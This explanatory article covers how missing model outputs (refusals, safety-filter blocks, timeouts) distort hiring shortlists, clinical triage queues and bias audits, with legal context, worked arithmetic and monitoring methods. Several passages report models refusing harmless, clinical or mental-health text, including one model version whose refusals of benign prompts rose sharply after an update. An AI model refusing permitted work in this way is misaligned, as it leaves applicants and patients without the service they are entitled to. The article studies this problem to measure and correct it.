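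Whether a court would find a disparate impact in the scoring step is less clear. In the example, 98% of group A and 90% of group B get a score. The ratio of these rates is 0.92, much closer to equal than the pass rates in *Teal*. The applicants could argue instead that the difference is statistically strong and that group B's members are five times as likely as group A's to go unscored.

### The position in December 2026

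In June 2026 the Justice Department published an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. Under the opinion, an employer only has to show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. A person who complains must prove that the specific practice caused the unequal result and name an alternative that would work equally well for the employer and produce less unequal results.

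An unscored applicant might meet that test more easily than most. The log records which step failed, and having a recruiter read the 52 résumés is an obvious alternative. The employer could object that this is less efficient because it takes nine hours of a recruiter's time, but that would be a weak objection for most employers with 100 interviews to conduct.

The government's personnel agency, OPM, has issued an interim rule that removes references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final rule rescinding them appears to have followed by early December 2026.

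DirectEmployers (2026) reports that in June the White House office that reviews regulations extended approval for the EEOC's data collection under the guidelines until June 2029, without changes. DirectEmployers advises federal contractors to treat the collection of applicants' race and sex as fully in effect. An employer needs those records for unscored applicants too in order to compare refusal rates between groups.

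The Justice Department's opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts, and *Teal* remains a Supreme Court precedent. The opinion also does not amend Title VII or end claims by private individuals or under state law (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). An employer is therefore less likely to face action by a federal agency over its unscored applicants than it was a few years ago, but those applicants can still sue.

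### Mobley v. Workday

The leading private case is against Workday. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's platform and alleges that all of them rejected him. He and others claim that Workday's AI tools discriminate, including against people over 40.

One of these tools compares an applicant's skills with those in the job advertisement and reports the match to the employer. Its possible results are "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" and "unable to score", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). At least one widely used product therefore shows the employer when there is no score, which is better than a blank or a zero. The outcome then depends on how the employer treats that label.

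The order let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over who were "denied employment recommendations". The court counted a recommendation as denied if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was something other than a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

An "unable to score" result meets the second condition, and the third if the employer saw it. Whether it meets the first is debatable, because the tool ran on the application but failed to score it. The court left open which results count as a recommendation. It asked whether anything below "strong" would be a denial and told the two sides to work out a definition. Workday argued that it doesn't recommend or screen out applicants at all.

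The court also held that applicants seeking an order to stop the practice don't have to show they would have got the job, because the injury is losing the chance to compete on equal terms. All 40 unscored people in group B could make that argument, including the 36 who would not have earned an interview. But claims for money may depend on their qualifications.

The court also distinguished Workday's own recommendations from software that only applies criteria the employer chose. It compared the latter to an employer sorting applicants in a spreadsheet, for which Workday would not be liable. If an employer's setting sends everyone marked "unable to score" to the bottom of the list, Workday could argue that the employer made that decision.

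Applicants had until March 7, 2026 to join the age claim, according to a press release from the law firm Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb (2026). In June 2026, a judge ruled that Workday must also face class-action claims about race and sex. Law360 reports that Workday does not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because attorney-client privilege protects it. The applicants may therefore need other evidence of how often the tools fail to score people and whether this affects some groups more. These rulings do not decide whether the tools discriminated.

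### New York City's scoring rate

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses certain automated hiring tools. For a tool that gives scores, the city's rules require the auditor to calculate each group's "scoring rate", which is the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate of any group.

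The rules do not state what to do with an applicant who has no score. In the example, the answer changes the published ratio:

| Treatment of the 52 | Scoring rate, A | Scoring rate, B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the sample | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Kept in the group totals, but not in the median | 49% | 45% | 0.92 |
| Stored as zero and kept in both | 51.7% | 47.5% | 0.92 |

An auditor who receives a file of only scored applicants will report perfect equality without doing anything wrong. The published summary must include the number of people whose race or sex is unknown, but the rules do not require a separate count of people without a score. The rules also set no minimum ratio, so a ratio of 0.92 or even 0.70 would not by itself stop the employer from using the tool.

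For tools that select or classify people, the rules use a selection rate, which can be the number who move forward divided by the number of applicants in the group. This calculation still includes the 52, and the ratio is 0.92.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The supplier must design such a system to keep logs, be suitably accurate and allow human oversight. The employer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, monitor how the system works, tell applicants that the system is in use, and assign competent people to oversee it.

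As passed in 2024, the Act applies these duties to hiring systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the date for hiring systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest. An employer with applicants in the EU should check the current text to see whether the duties already apply.

None of these duties sets a rule for missing scores, but several would be hard to meet without one. A person overseeing the system can't correct a gap that the shortlist doesn't show, and a log that stores a refusal as zero is inaccurate. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. For an unscored applicant at the bottom of the list, an accurate explanation would be that the model returned no score and the software ranked the applicant as if they had scored lowest.

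## A medical triage queue worked through

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care. Clinics now do some of this by text because many patients write instead of phoning. Messages sent through online patient accounts rose 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care*. Medical assistants or care coordinators usually read the messages first, but clinics that serve poorer patients often have too few of these staff (*AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*). A clinic might therefore have a language model label each message "urgent" or "routine" so that a nurse sees the urgent ones first.

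A missing label can do more harm here than in hiring, because a patient may get worse while waiting. The patients who most need help may also be the most likely to get no label, because messages about an overdose, self-harm, a rape or a violent partner are often urgent and contain the kind of language that triggers safety filters.

### How often models decline clinical text

Nobody appears to have published how often a model in a working clinic fails to label urgent messages, compared with routine ones. The closest measurement is in *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), which asked 15 models to label 600 Reddit posts for crises such as suicidal thoughts, rape and child abuse. Google's filter blocked 14 of the posts sent to Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the prompt described the task as research.

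The accuracy figures for each label make it possible to work out what the blocked posts were about. Some posts have several labels:

| Clinicians' label | Posts with this label | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Rape | 73 | 7 |
| Sexual harassment | 63 | 7 |
| Child abuse | 40 | 6 |
| Self-harm | 104 | 0 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 146 | 0 |
| Domestic violence | 58 | 0 |
| No crisis | 186 | 1 |

The filter therefore blocked 13 of the 414 posts that described a crisis (3.1%) and one of the 186 that did not (0.5%). This supports the worry about triage only weakly, because the numbers are small and 18 of the 20 crisis labels on the blocked posts referred to past events, which a nurse might not treat as urgent.

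Other filters do react to mentions of suicide. In *The Average Patient* (2026), language models played psychiatric patients in interviews, and a cloud platform's filter removed Llama 3.3's answer to the question about suicidal thoughts in 78.8% of one set of interviews. Many of these answers may have been denials. In a direct test, the filter blocked all four denials that repeated the question's wording and none of the four that avoided naming suicide. Such a filter could block a message from a patient who writes that they have never thought of hurting themselves.

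The filter in that study also did not consistently block more prompts for sicker patients. On an eating disorder questionnaire, it blocked up to about 20% of prompts describing more severe illness. But on a depression questionnaire, it blocked about 27% of prompts for one version of a mildly depressed patient and none for a severely depressed one.

Hospital notes can also lead to missing answers. In *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to answer patients' questions from their records. In 11 cases a filter silently returned nothing, and retrying usually worked. In eight others, all with sensitive clinical content, the model itself refused, and prompts asking it to correct its reply did not help. The team ran the same cases many times, so these counts do not give a rate per request.

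Models vary widely in how often they refuse. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, sent eight models posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, declined to engage with 21–28% of them, depending on the source of the posts. Llama 3.1 8B declined 10–19% and GPT-4o mini 3–7%, while most of the others almost never did. The study tested conversational replies, and a model that won't chat about suicide may still label a message. When the researchers added a response protocol written with clinicians, the models that had refused most refused less often and gave safer replies. A clinic could try adding a similar protocol to its triage prompt.

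Refusals are rarer on medical questions in general. *HealMed* (2026) reports refusal rates from zero to 0.44% for four models, although GPT-4o refused 2% of questions in Zulu. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models 610 conversations related to mental health. Claude Opus 5 returned empty refusals for ten of them and Claude Fable 5 for three, while the other 18 models refused none.

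None of those 13 conversations was about suicide or self-harm. One came from a 35-year-old father who asked whether his sudden chest pains were stress or a reason to see a doctor. In another, someone wanted to stop taking an anxiety medicine immediately but didn't know which one it was. A clinic that checks only messages about self-harm for missing labels would overlook cases like these.

### How studies count the missing answers

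Byun and colleagues leave the 14 blocked posts out of their main results but also report results that count them as errors. Counting them lowers Gemini's average recall, the share of each label's posts that it found, from 90.6% to 87.2%. The lower figure is more useful to a clinic, because a blocked message still comes from a patient.

*Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models* (Huang, Socrates and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 searched 200 emergency department notes for a history of jail or prison. The researchers omitted three notes that a filter had blocked. In the other 197, GPT-4 found every patient with such a history. If all three omitted notes also recorded one and were counted as misses, GPT-4 would have found about 97% of these patients.

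Flathers and colleagues graded each refusal as the model's answer, which gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 0.620 and third place. Leaving the refusals out would raise its score to 0.631, above the first-place model's 0.627, although the top five models were statistically tied.

In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, reviewers recorded "no explicit triage recommendation" when a reply did not state how soon or where the patient should get care. They kept this category separate from under-triage, which means treating a case as less urgent than it is. A clinic could do the same in its records.

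### Twenty-nine gaps in 1,000 messages

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages a day, of which 50 are urgent. The model gives no label to 20% of the urgent messages and 2% of the others. Both rates are invented for illustration, and the 20% is near the top of the range measured so far. Assume for now that every label the model gives is right.

| | Urgent | Not urgent | All | Share urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
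| Labelled | 40 | 931 | 971 | 4.1% |
| No label | 10 | 19 | 29 | 34% |
| All messages | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

Coverage is 97.1%, but a fifth of the urgent patients have no label. A message without a label is about eight times as likely to be urgent as one with a label.

The clinic could handle the 29 unlabelled messages in four ways. It could mark them all "routine", which is how an alert system behaves when it fails open. It could mark them all "urgent", so that a nurse opens each patient's record and phones them, which takes about 15 minutes per patient. It could estimate their urgency from the labelled messages. Or a nurse could first read the messages, which takes about three minutes each, and phone only the urgent patients.

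| Rule for the 29 gaps | Urgent messages left in the routine queue | Extra work per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mark as routine | 10 | None |
| Estimate from labelled messages | 10 | None |
| Mark as urgent | 0 | 19 unnecessary calls, or 4¾ hours |
| Nurse reads each one first | 0 | 29 short reads, or about 1½ hours |

The estimate fails because it gives each unlabeled message a 4.1% chance of being urgent, when the true share is 34%. The software would predict about one urgent message among the 29, with no basis for picking out any of them. Adding details to the estimate, such as whether a message mentions self-harm, would help only if the model labels some messages that mention it.

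The wrong estimate can also lead the clinic to choose the wrong rule. At the true share of urgent messages, marking all 29 as urgent causes 19 unnecessary calls and keeps 10 urgent messages out of the routine queue. This is worthwhile if leaving an urgent message in the routine queue does more than 1.9 times as much harm as an unnecessary call. Using the 4.1% estimate, the clinic would think it worthwhile only if the harm were more than 23 times as great.

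For one week, nurses could review every case where the model gave no answer and record which ones were urgent. About 200 such cases would be enough to estimate the share that were urgent to within roughly seven percentage points.

Wrong labels may cause more harm than missing ones. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compares two triage systems on 10,030 cases, using a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. One system placed 45.1% of level 1 patients at level 3, 4 or 5. If the clinic's model made mistakes at that rate, far more than ten urgent messages would go to the routine queue, and no rule for missing labels would catch them.

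### When few nurses are available

Suppose the clinic has one nurse on duty day and night to phone urgent patients. At 15 minutes a call, the nurse can make 96 calls a day. If messages arrive at random and calls vary widely in length, queueing theory gives the average wait before a call:

Average wait = average call length × share of time busy ÷ (1 − share of time busy)

If the software marks messages the model left unlabelled as routine, the nurse calls only the 40 patients whom the model labelled urgent. The nurse is busy 42% of the time, and these patients wait about 11 minutes. The other ten urgent patients wait until someone reads the routine messages, perhaps two days later. If the software marks unlabelled messages as urgent, the nurse makes 69 calls and all 50 urgent patients wait about 38 minutes. The second rule is better for the patients as a group, although the 40 whom the model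 labelled urgent wait about 27 minutes longer.

It stops working if the model leaves too many harmless messages unlabelled. Under this rule every urgent message reaches the nurse, with or without a label, so only gaps among the other 950 add to the load:

| Share of non-urgent messages without a label | Calls needed per day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 16 minutes |
| 2% | 69 | 38 minutes |
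| 3% | 78.5 | 67 minutes |
| 4% | 88 | 2¾ hours |
| 4.5% | 92.75 | 7 hours |
| 5% | 97.5 | Grows every day |

The limit is about 4.8%, but waits become dangerous well before that. If the nurse instead spends three minutes reading each message that has no model output before deciding whether to call, the limit rises to about 23%. Reading first is the better rule here, as long as the nurse can judge urgency from the message alone.

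A 5% rate on harmless text is plausible for some models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmless instructions for a robot that looks after patients, and they refused 11.9% on average.

The rate can also jump when the model changes. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a puzzle test, a filter blocked 206 of 600 attempts with Claude Fable 5 and 585 of 600 with Claude Fable 5.1. The puzzles were not medical texts, and nothing suggests that a filter would block clinical messages as often. But if an update left 97.5% of a day's messages unlabelled, one nurse would need nearly 49 hours to read them.

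The clinic needs a plan for such a day, like going back to the previous model or calling in more staff. The software could also reply immediately to every patient without a label, explaining how to get emergency help. The nurse should still call, because a list of crisis numbers alone may not address the patient's distress, as Goel and colleagues point out.

### Tests that nobody ordered

The information a model receives can also have gaps. Doctors order a blood test when they think a patient may need it, so a missing result can indicate how ill they thought the patient was. Researchers call this informative missingness. For example, doctors often measure lactate in the blood when they suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a record has no lactate result, it may be because nobody suspected sepsis.

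Triage studies differ in how they handle incomplete records. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) uses records from a Boston emergency department, but only from visits with every triage field filled in, and it excludes patients who left before being seen. Its results may not apply to patients who were too ill for staff to finish the form. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* covers 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital and includes vital signs only when staff had recorded them, so its inputs are closer to what a model would receive in use.

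In *Mind the data gap*, Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025) tested how missing inputs affect a model's predictions. They gave ten language models the recent laboratory results of 5,000 hospital patients and asked for the chance that each patient would die in hospital, stay more than seven days or return within 30 days. Some prompts left out tests the patient had not had, while others listed them as "not measured". They also tried each version with an instruction to consider why tests might be missing.

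They first confirmed that missing values helped predict outcomes. In a simple statistical model of deaths, eight of the ten strongest predictors were flags for missing values. The strongest predictor for long stays was a missing blood oxygen measurement, which pointed to a shorter stay.

The language models used this information inconsistently. Listing the missing tests and adding the instruction shifted predictions of death by more than 16% for Qwen 3 14B and 11% for GPT-OSS 20B. The changes made GPT-OSS 20B better at predicting long stays but worse at predicting deaths. With the instruction, Qwen 3 14B's stated probabilities became less accurate on all three tasks. Larger models tended to benefit more, but most of the estimates behind that pattern were not statistically significant. Results were similar at a second hospital, so it is unlikely that the models had simply memorised the first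 hospital's public data.

As with the missing-value flags described earlier, a hospital has to recheck such patterns when its practice changes, for example if it starts measuring lactate in everyone who arrives with a fever.

A model should sometimes give no answer because its input lacks necessary information. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) removed context from 300 medical exam questions, and four leading models still responded inappropriately to 9–22% of them. In triage, it may be best to leave a message that says only "it's worse today" unlabeled until a nurse has asked what "it" is.

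Missing tests and missing predictions need separate records, because a change meant to deal with one can affect the other. When Kobayashi and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to consider why tests were missing, the number of patients without a usable readmission prediction rose from 189 to 764 out of 5,000. The researchers compared the models only on patients for whom every model gave a usable probability, so their accuracy figures do not reflect this increase. A hospital would still have to decide what to do about the 764 patients.

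## Auditing and monitoring a system that leaves gaps

The hospital study compared models only on patients who received a usable prediction, and many audits for bias have the same limit. An auditor collects a model's replies about different groups, deletes refusals such as "I can't assist with that request" because they contain nothing to score, and checks the rest for signs of prejudice. If the model refuses requests about one group more often, deleting the refusals removes the evidence of that difference.

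### An audit that missed the refusals

Afifah Kashif and colleagues measured this effect in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, using prompts about Americans and North Koreans with a current or past mental health condition. One set of prompts asked three small open models how they would feel about situations such as renting the person a room. The other asked what should be done in situations such as a request for housing assistance. Each set produced 360 responses.

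Of the three, only Llama 3.1 refused:

| Set | Refused, North Korean | Refused, American | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 (1.52 to 3.31) |
| Actions | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 (1.51 to 2.07) |

A standard audit would delete all 154 refusals. The researchers first scored the remaining answers with seven tools: two word lists, a classifier trained on toxic comments, and four language models acting as judges. Then they restored the refusals and scored everything again. The table shows the results for the four tools that separated the groups. A ratio above 1 means the tool found more bias in responses about North Koreans.

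| Tool | Feelings, answers only | Feelings, with refusals | Actions, answers only | Actions, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon (word list) | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| HurtLex (word list) | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| Llama judge | 2.38 | 2.03 | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral judge | 4.96 | 3.78 | None flagged | None flagged |

With every tool except HurtLex, restoring the refusals made North Koreans look less badly treated, because the tools counted nearly every polite refusal as an unbiased response. A group therefore gained more unbiased responses the more often the model refused to answer about it. The Mistral judge's ratios imply that it flagged 34 of 137 answers about North Koreans and 8 of 160 about Americans. Adding 43 refusals about North Koreans, none of them flagged, lowers the flagged share from 24.8% to 18.9%. Adding 20 refusals about Americans, one of them flagged,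 leaves the share at 5%.

The HurtLex result moved in the other direction because the software splits "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on its list of hurtful words. When the researchers removed that entry, the ratios with refusals included fell to 0.77 and 0.97.

For 10 of the 154, the Llama judge did describe the refusal itself as unequal service. But it also objected to refusals about Americans, because it evaluated one response at a time, with no information about which group the model refused more. A more accurate judge would have the same problem, since the gap shows up only when someone compares the groups.

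Auditors can also miscount refusals. The researchers' original search pattern missed twenty of Llama's refusals in the actions set, all about North Koreans, because of curly apostrophes. This lowered the count for North Koreans from 58 to 38 and the ratio from 1.76 to 1.15. With 60 prompts per group, a difference that small could easily arise by chance, so an auditor would probably have ignored it.

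### Reporting refusals and bias separately

The researchers recommend a two-channel audit, which reports each group's refusal rate alongside the bias among answered cases so that neither result obscures the other. For the feelings set, the report would state that Llama refused 72% of prompts about North Koreans and 33% of those about Americans. It would also state that, among the answers from all three models, the Mistral judge flagged 25% of those about North Koreans and 5% of those about Americans.

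They also suggest a separate category for responses that begin with a disclaimer, such as "As an AI", and then answer. In the feelings set, 28 of 160 answers about Americans did this, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. Missing answers distorted this comparison too. Most of the disclaimers came from Llama, which had refused most of the North Korean prompts, so hedging looked more common in answers about Americans. Among the prompts Llama answered, the rates were similar, at 18 of 40 for Americans and 7 of 17 for North Koreans.

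The study shows that an audit can miss a refusal gap, but it doesn't show how common such gaps are. It tested three small models, only one of which refused, using prompts designed to bring out bias. Llama may have refused because of sanctions on North Korea rather than because of nationality, and repeating the study with other countries could test this. One person checked the refusals by hand, and nobody used a random sample to estimate how many the search had missed.

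### Counting cases in and out

An employer can calculate refusal rates by group only if it knows how many people entered each stage. Medical journals ask for similar counts in reports of clinical trials. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current checklist. For each group, researchers should report how many people they assigned to it, how many received the treatment and how many they analysed, as well as everyone lost or excluded, with reasons.

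*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* explains that people who drop out of a trial are unlikely to be typical, and that unequal losses between groups may especially suggest bias. It also distinguishes patients who leave from patients whom the researchers remove. A pipeline likewise needs to distinguish résumés that the model refused from those that the employer's code dropped.

Here is a flow count for the employer with 1,000 applicants, which had no model score for 12 people in group A and 40 in group B. The causes are invented:

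| Stage | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications received | 600 | 400 |
| Lost: text extraction failed | 2 | 2 |
| Sent to the model | 598 | 398 |
| Lost: refusal or classifier block | 4 | 32 |
| Lost: timeout | 6 | 6 |
| Scored by the model | 588 | 360 |
| Added: scored by a recruiter | 12 | 40 |
| Considered for the shortlist | 600 | 400 |

Refusals and blocks affected 0.7% of group A's résumés and 8% of group B's. They account for most of the difference, so fixing the network would barely reduce it.

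The number of inputs should also equal the number of recorded outcomes. If 398 résumés go to the model and the software records 360 scores, 32 refusals and 4 timeouts, two applicants are missing with no recorded reason. A faulty join or a filter that drops NULLs could cause this, and no record of the model's replies would show it.

Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reports on 25 of 27 checklist items. This doesn't prove that the checklist caused the difference, since more careful journals may also be more likely to endorse it.

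### Coverage with a margin of error

Coverage in the example is 98% for group A and 90% for group B. Each figure needs an interval, because a small group's coverage can change a lot by chance. The Wilson interval suits shares close to 0% or 100%. If p is the coverage, n is the number of applicants and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The intervals are 96.5% to 98.9% for group A and 86.7% to 92.6% for group B. They do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

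Suppose a third group has only 20 applicants and the model scores all of them. The simplest textbook interval would run from 100% to 100%, as if the employer were certain. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%, so the group's true coverage could still be worse than group B's. The employer can learn more by combining several rounds of hiring, provided neither the model nor the prompt changed between them.

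### Limits that stop a run

An employer that checks these figures only once a year will find a problem long after it has rejected people. It also needs an automatic limit for each group, which BigQuery's max_error_ratio does not provide.

Databricks' *Manage data quality with pipeline expectations* describes a more flexible tool. A developer writes a rule for the data and chooses what happens when a record breaks it. The software can stop and undo the update to the table. It can also drop the record or, by default, keep it, according to Microsoft, which offers the same feature. If an employer requires every score to be present and chooses to drop violations, the software would delete the former soldier's record. But stopping the whole run because of one résumé is usually too strict.

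A better approach is to apply the rule to a summary table with one row per group. Suppose the model normally leaves 2% of scores missing, and the limit stops the run if a group has seven or more missing in a batch of 100. If the rate hasn't changed, this will happen by chance about once in 250 batches. If the group's true rate rises to 10%, the limit has an 88% chance of catching it in the first batch. With ten groups, there would be a false alarm about once in 25 batches, which is probably tolerable if someone can check the cause quickly.

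Microsoft warns that the software does not record its usual quality metrics when a rule stops an update. The employer should therefore save the counts separately beforehand. Otherwise, it will know that something failed but not how many people the failure affected.

Stopping is reasonable for a shortlist, which can wait a day. In the clinic's triage queue, stopping could leave urgent messages unread, so when the limit is reached, the system should instead alert staff and send the unlabelled messages to a nurse.

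### Rechecking after a change

A pipeline that passed its tests in March can fail them in April because the provider has changed the model or its filter. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested three successive versions of Claude Opus by sending each the same 141 biology prompts five times. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Version 4.7 usually refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had usually answered, and no prompts changed in the other direction. Its refusal rate for harmless prompts was 76.6%, up from 32.9%. The older versions already refused every prompt in the study's "dual-use" category, those with both legitimate and harmful uses, so the extra refusals brought no gain there. An employer that skipped the test for 4.7 because the previous update had changed almost nothing would have missed the increase in refusals.

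*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, proposes a simple measure of such changes. The employer keeps a fixed set of test cases, runs them through both versions, and calculates:

D = share of cases whose type of outcome differs between the versions

Outcomes include an answer, an abstention and a referral to a person. If a biology prompt counts as refused when the model refused it in at least three of its five trials, D is 0 for the change from 4.5 to 4.6 and 16% (23 ÷ 141) for the change to 4.7.

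D can reveal changes that don't affect coverage. Suppose an update makes a model refuse 10 of 200 test résumés that it used to score, and score 10 that it used to refuse. Coverage stays the same, but D is 10%, and the ten people who lost their scores may have something in common. *RADE* cautions that D doesn't measure harm, because a change may be an improvement, and that D can't detect a score falling from 80 to 40. The employer should therefore compare the scores too. It should also run the old version twice, because some models refuse inconsistently, which puts D above zero even without an update.

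The test set should include the kinds of résumé that have caused refusals before, such as those that mention firearms, and similar numbers of résumés from each group. *RADE* recommends adding a fresh set, since the applicants change.

Testing only after announced updates isn't enough. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals by OpenAI's models on Wikipedia content and found shifts on particular topics that OpenAI had not documented. At one point GPT-4.1 refused 30% of the content about abortion.

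Alarms for technical errors will not detect such changes if replies still arrive normally. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how developers reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 was following instructions differently, although OpenAI had announced no update. They posted these reports on a forum about a week after the change began, and nobody's monitoring had raised an alarm. The paper recommends tracking the distribution of outputs, such as the length of replies. An employer could monitor outcomes more directly with a daily chart of each outcome code by group.

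### People who leave no outcome

An employer that fixes its filter may still have the effects of the old gaps in its data. If the old software rejected every applicant without a score, none of them has a performance record. A new model trained on how well past employees performed would therefore learn only from people who passed the old filter.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gave this problem its name and uses bail as its example. A court learns whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if a judge releases that defendant. The cases with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample.

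D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem at a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to know whether a model would have made better decisions on past applications than its loan officers had. When the model would have rejected someone an officer approved, the repayment record showed which decision was right. But there was no repayment record for applicants the officers had rejected, so the company couldn't check the cases where the model would have approved them.

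A company can test whether a new system should be stricter much more easily than whether it should be more generous, because it only sees outcomes for the people it accepted. Suppose a new hiring model would have chosen 100 past applicants, of whom the employer hired 85 and rejected 15 because they had no score. If 60 of the 85 did well, the new model's success rate is between 60%, if none of the other 15 would have done well, and 75%, if all of them would have.

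*The Selective Labels Problem* offers a partial remedy that uses differences between decision-makers. If some judges release many more defendants than others, their cases show outcomes for defendants whom stricter judges would have detained. This can't help if one filter blocks the same résumés for every recruiter, because nobody has a record of how those applicants perform.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that a model repeatedly retrained only on outcomes for people it accepted can end up arbitrarily far from the model that retraining on everyone's outcomes would produce.

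The usual measures may not reveal that a model is becoming more unfair. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, simulated a bank that repeatedly retrained its model on its own customers, using three sets of real loan data. Overall accuracy fell slightly, but precision and recall improved. Someone watching only those two measures would have thought the model was getting better while it became more unfair to people it wrongly rejected.

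### Guessing the missing outcomes

Lenders have worked on this problem for decades, using methods called reject inference to infer how rejected applicants would have repaid. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) tested these methods on unusually good data, because the online lender Monedo had approved some loans at random. Those customers' repayments showed how well each method worked for applicants in general. Several of the researchers worked at Monedo at the time.

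They trained models in different ways and measured each one's AUC, the chance that the model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repays. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Treatment of rejected applicants in training | AUC |
|---|---|
| Label them all as defaulters | 0.668 |
| Leave them out | 0.798 |
| Leave them out, but reweight accepted customers to resemble all applicants | 0.804 |
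| Label a selected few with a model's predictions | 0.817 |

Labelling every rejected applicant as a defaulter, which resembles giving every unscored applicant a zero, was by far the worst of these choices. The best was Kozodoi and colleagues' own method, which adds only some of the rejected applicants because wrong guesses about the rest would do more harm than good. It improved only slightly on leaving out all rejected applicants, and the researchers describe the potential of reject inference as modest.

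They found a much larger problem in how lenders test their models. In a simulation, a lender that tested its model only on past customers expected about 1.4% of the people it accepted to default, but about 21% did. Their remedy is to estimate each rejected applicant's chance of default from an existing score, simulate outcomes many times, and test the model on accepted and rejected applicants together. On the real loans, this cut the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.123 to 0.011. An employer would find this method harder to copy because its unscored applicants have no existing score to start from, though a recruiter's rating could be used instead.

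Reject inference also depends on assumptions that the data may not support. One way to correct for outcomes that are missing not at random (MNAR) requires a recorded detail that predicts repayment but did not affect who got a loan. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and found no such detail. This problem is general because a lender trying to predict repayment will use every detail that helps, so each useful detail also affects who gets a loan. A safety filter isn't designed to predict job performance, so an employer might more easily find such a detail when the gaps come only from refusals.

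The more reliable solution is to collect some of the missing outcomes. In later simulations, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) had a lender deliberately approve some applicants whom its model rejected. Approving 2–5% of them was enough to show how serious the problem was, at almost no cost. These approvals improved the lender's decisions about whom to reject, although judged by accuracy alone, it should not have made any.

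For an employer with 52 unscored applicants, 5% is fewer than three people per round, so the employer would need many rounds to learn much. If a recruiter reads all 52 résumés instead, the employer can interview the strongest applicants and use the performance records of anyone it hires to train the next model.
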